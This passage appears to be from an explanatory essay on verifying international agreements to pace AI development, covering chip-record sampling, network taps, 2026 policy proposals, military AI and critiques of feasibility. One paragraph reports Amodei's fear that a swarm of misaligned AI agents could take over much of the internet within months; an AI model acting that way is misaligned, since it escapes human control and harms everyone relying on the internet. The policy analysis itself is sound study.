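The three human methods need little preparation. If each had only a 15 percent chance of exposing a violation in time, and they worked independently, together they would have a 39 percent chance. That is more than the 32 percent that deters a breakout in Gan's illustrative example. But a government that told few people and intimidated its staff would weaken all three methods at once, so the combined chance could be much lower.

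The technical methods promise more precision. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes one design:

1. A network tap captures the data moving in and out of the chips, and the host commits to a record that it cannot change later.
2. Inspectors choose some of the records at random.
3. Computers with no outside connection check the chosen records, for instance by repeating the calculations.

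A small sample of records can be enough. If 1 percent of the records were false, checking 300 would expose the fraud with 95 percent probability. But honest records must pass reliably, and AI chips can give slightly different results when they repeat a calculation. If one honest record in a thousand failed, 300 checks would produce at least one false alarm 26 percent of the time.

A sample cannot reveal work that the tap never captured, so some designs would also wipe the chips' memory at intervals to destroy anything unrecorded. In an initial test by the engineering firm Amodo, wiping a single rack reportedly took about 24 hours and left more than 100 terabytes untouched.

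Amodo is building a pilot that combines network taps with repeated calculations on one rack of Nvidia H200s. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* also describes a test site run by the start-up Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team tries to defeat verification methods on racks of H100 servers. The team controls the test plan and publishes both its failures and its successes. These experiments are useful but small, since a rack holds a few dozen chips and a leading training run uses tens of thousands.

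Baker and colleagues found plausible answers to every implementation problem they identified, but they expect that determined states could get around chip features, taps and sensors until research makes substantial progress. The AI Futures Project's Plan A allows one to two years to develop the technology, according to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026).

### What the proposals of 2026 assume

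Two of that year's proposals depend on tools still under development. On 28 July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing AI development. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, assessed the letter in August and recommended that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to draw up joint guidelines and prepare verification measures.

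The other proposal is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents as a recommendation, not a forecast. In the scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. As *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* explains, each country declares its computing infrastructure, and all new training stops for a time. Inspectors probably verify the halt by confirming that chips run only existing models. The two countries later resume development under a joint regime, which Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* calls the linchpin of the plan.

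| Proposal | What it would restrain | Monitoring it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter (July) | Automated AI research | New tools, which the government would help to develop |
| Plan A (July) | AI development in all countries | 98.5 percent of chips in audited sites, with new research made public |
| Amodei's three steps (September) | The pace of leading companies, then of countries | Evaluators inside each company; for countries, methods still to be settled |
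| Pachocki's limits (November) | Loss, along with other measurements | Honest figures from each company, or someone to check them |

Plan A would make algorithms visible by requiring developers to publish their advances. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* supports such openness because people could learn which developments are frightening and stop pursuing them. But secret projects could use the published algorithms too, so the safety of this part of the plan depends on an accurate count of the chips.

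A harsher way to sustain cooperation is to threaten to sabotage or destroy a rival's data centres. Fudenberg and Koh mention this option, which appears in both Plan A and an earlier strategy paper by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues. The threat requires no inspectors, but the country making it must know where the data centres are and have good evidence that its rival is racing. It would also give every government a reason to hide or scatter its chips, which would make them harder to count.

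*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a plan that starts within companies, with evaluators who have employee-like access, much like the supervisors regulators sometimes place in banks. They would check safety practices, report incidents and examine the training process as well as finished models. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits, with government help where the law makes coordination difficult. The last step is an agreement with authoritarian governments, but Amodei says only that states must take verification seriously at that stage.

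He fears that a swarm of misaligned AI agents could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months, but the verification technology in Plan A takes one to two years to develop. Evaluators can start sooner, and Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) reports that Anthropic has begun working with them. It also calls for laws requiring evaluators, audits and a speed limit on AI that improves itself. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz thinks that even Anthropic's best practices are far from adequate. If he is right, the race would still be dangerous even if evaluators confirmed that every company was keeping its promises.

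Governments and companies have also made commitments, but these let rivals see little of one another. Amodei says that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, advocates steps similar to his evaluators. Reuters reported in December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Rivals will learn only what these auditors are allowed to publish, which will be conclusions without most of the evidence if METR's experience at Anthropic is typical.

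Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November, promising outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the call sets no deadlines, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The White House has also taken steps towards an incident hotline with China. An alert may hint at what a rival has built, but a lack of alerts would not show that the rival has slowed down.

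### Military AI

Counting weapons reveals little about military AI because much of the capability lies in software. A drone looks the same before and after an update that lets it find targets without a pilot, and an army can quickly copy the update to thousands of drones. An inspector can therefore count the drones without learning what they can do. The launcher limits in SALT I had a similar weakness, since they did not limit how many warheads each missile could carry.

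A cover could hide a warhead's design from START inspectors, but it is harder to hide the design of software and still let inspectors learn what it does. An inspector who could study a drone's targeting model might find out how to fool it, so inspection carries an unusually high security risk. The host could also load different software after the inspector left. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, finds workable approaches to several kinds of AI agreement but predicts severe political barriers to verifying AI in weapons and mobile devices.

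States could check the training of large military models more easily than their use, since training takes place in data centres. Baker and colleagues include limits on military AI among the rules their methods might cover. But their methods apply only to work on thousands of chips, and a model small enough to run on a drone may need far fewer.

Negotiators could exempt military systems, which would spare both sides the most sensitive inspections, but a state could then move forbidden work into an exempt data centre. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* argues that without the exemption, inspectors would need methods that work against a state determined to cheat, and that totals such as the number of operations in a training run would probably not be enough. An agreement limited to civilian AI might therefore be easier to verify, but it would not cover the military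 uses that worry rival armies most.

### Is verification feasible?

Supporters of verification can point out that leading models still depend on expensive, distinctive chips, and that an inspector can combine several imperfect methods. Amodo compares the task to nuclear verification, which governments developed through years of research and joint experiments with their rivals. The comparison is encouraging about the engineering, but unlike missile silos, the same chips can produce more capable AI when someone publishes a better algorithm.

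An agreement might also need less monitoring if governments came to fear AI more. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that either pause or race towards superintelligence, where racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. If the states consider a loss of control bad enough, each pauses whatever the other does. If they consider it less bad, each may pause only if it expects the other to, and monitoring could give them that confidence. Between these two levels of concern, the leader may pause while the laggard races, and the leader would then learn from monitoring only that its rival was catching up. Roussel and his co-authors acknowledge that a lack of verification could make a moratorium infeasible even when it would benefit both states.

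In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman rejects Plan A's claim that its verification is "trustless". He argues that each side would still have to trust the first declaration of chips, the monitoring devices, the inspectors, the rules for classifying evidence and the bodies that settle disputes. Each would also have to trust its rival not to use inspections for spying. He adds that the plan needs declarations covering about 99 percent of the world's AI computing power, and that many of the systems essential to it do not exist.

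Audits must cover a very large share of chips because secret projects benefit from every improvement in algorithms. If 98.5 percent of chips are in audited sites, the rest have one sixty-seventh of the world's AI computing power. Suppose one secret project controls all of those hidden chips, and better algorithms cut the computing power needed for any given capability by two-thirds each year. After about four years, the project could do what all the world's chips could have done at the start. Plan A assumes that inspectors have about ten years before untrackable computing power becomes a serious threat. The project would need that long only if algorithms became no more than about 1.5 times as efficient each year. A pause in research would slow algorithmic progress, but nobody knows whether it would slow it enough.

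Friedman's other objection is that even if every device worked, monitoring could show whether a state had broken an agreement but could not make it want to stay in one as technology, leaders and the balance of power changed. The United States left the Iran nuclear agreement despite good monitoring. AI could change the balance of power much faster than centrifuges did, so governments might have to renegotiate limits often, and each time they would need to know how far ahead the other side was.
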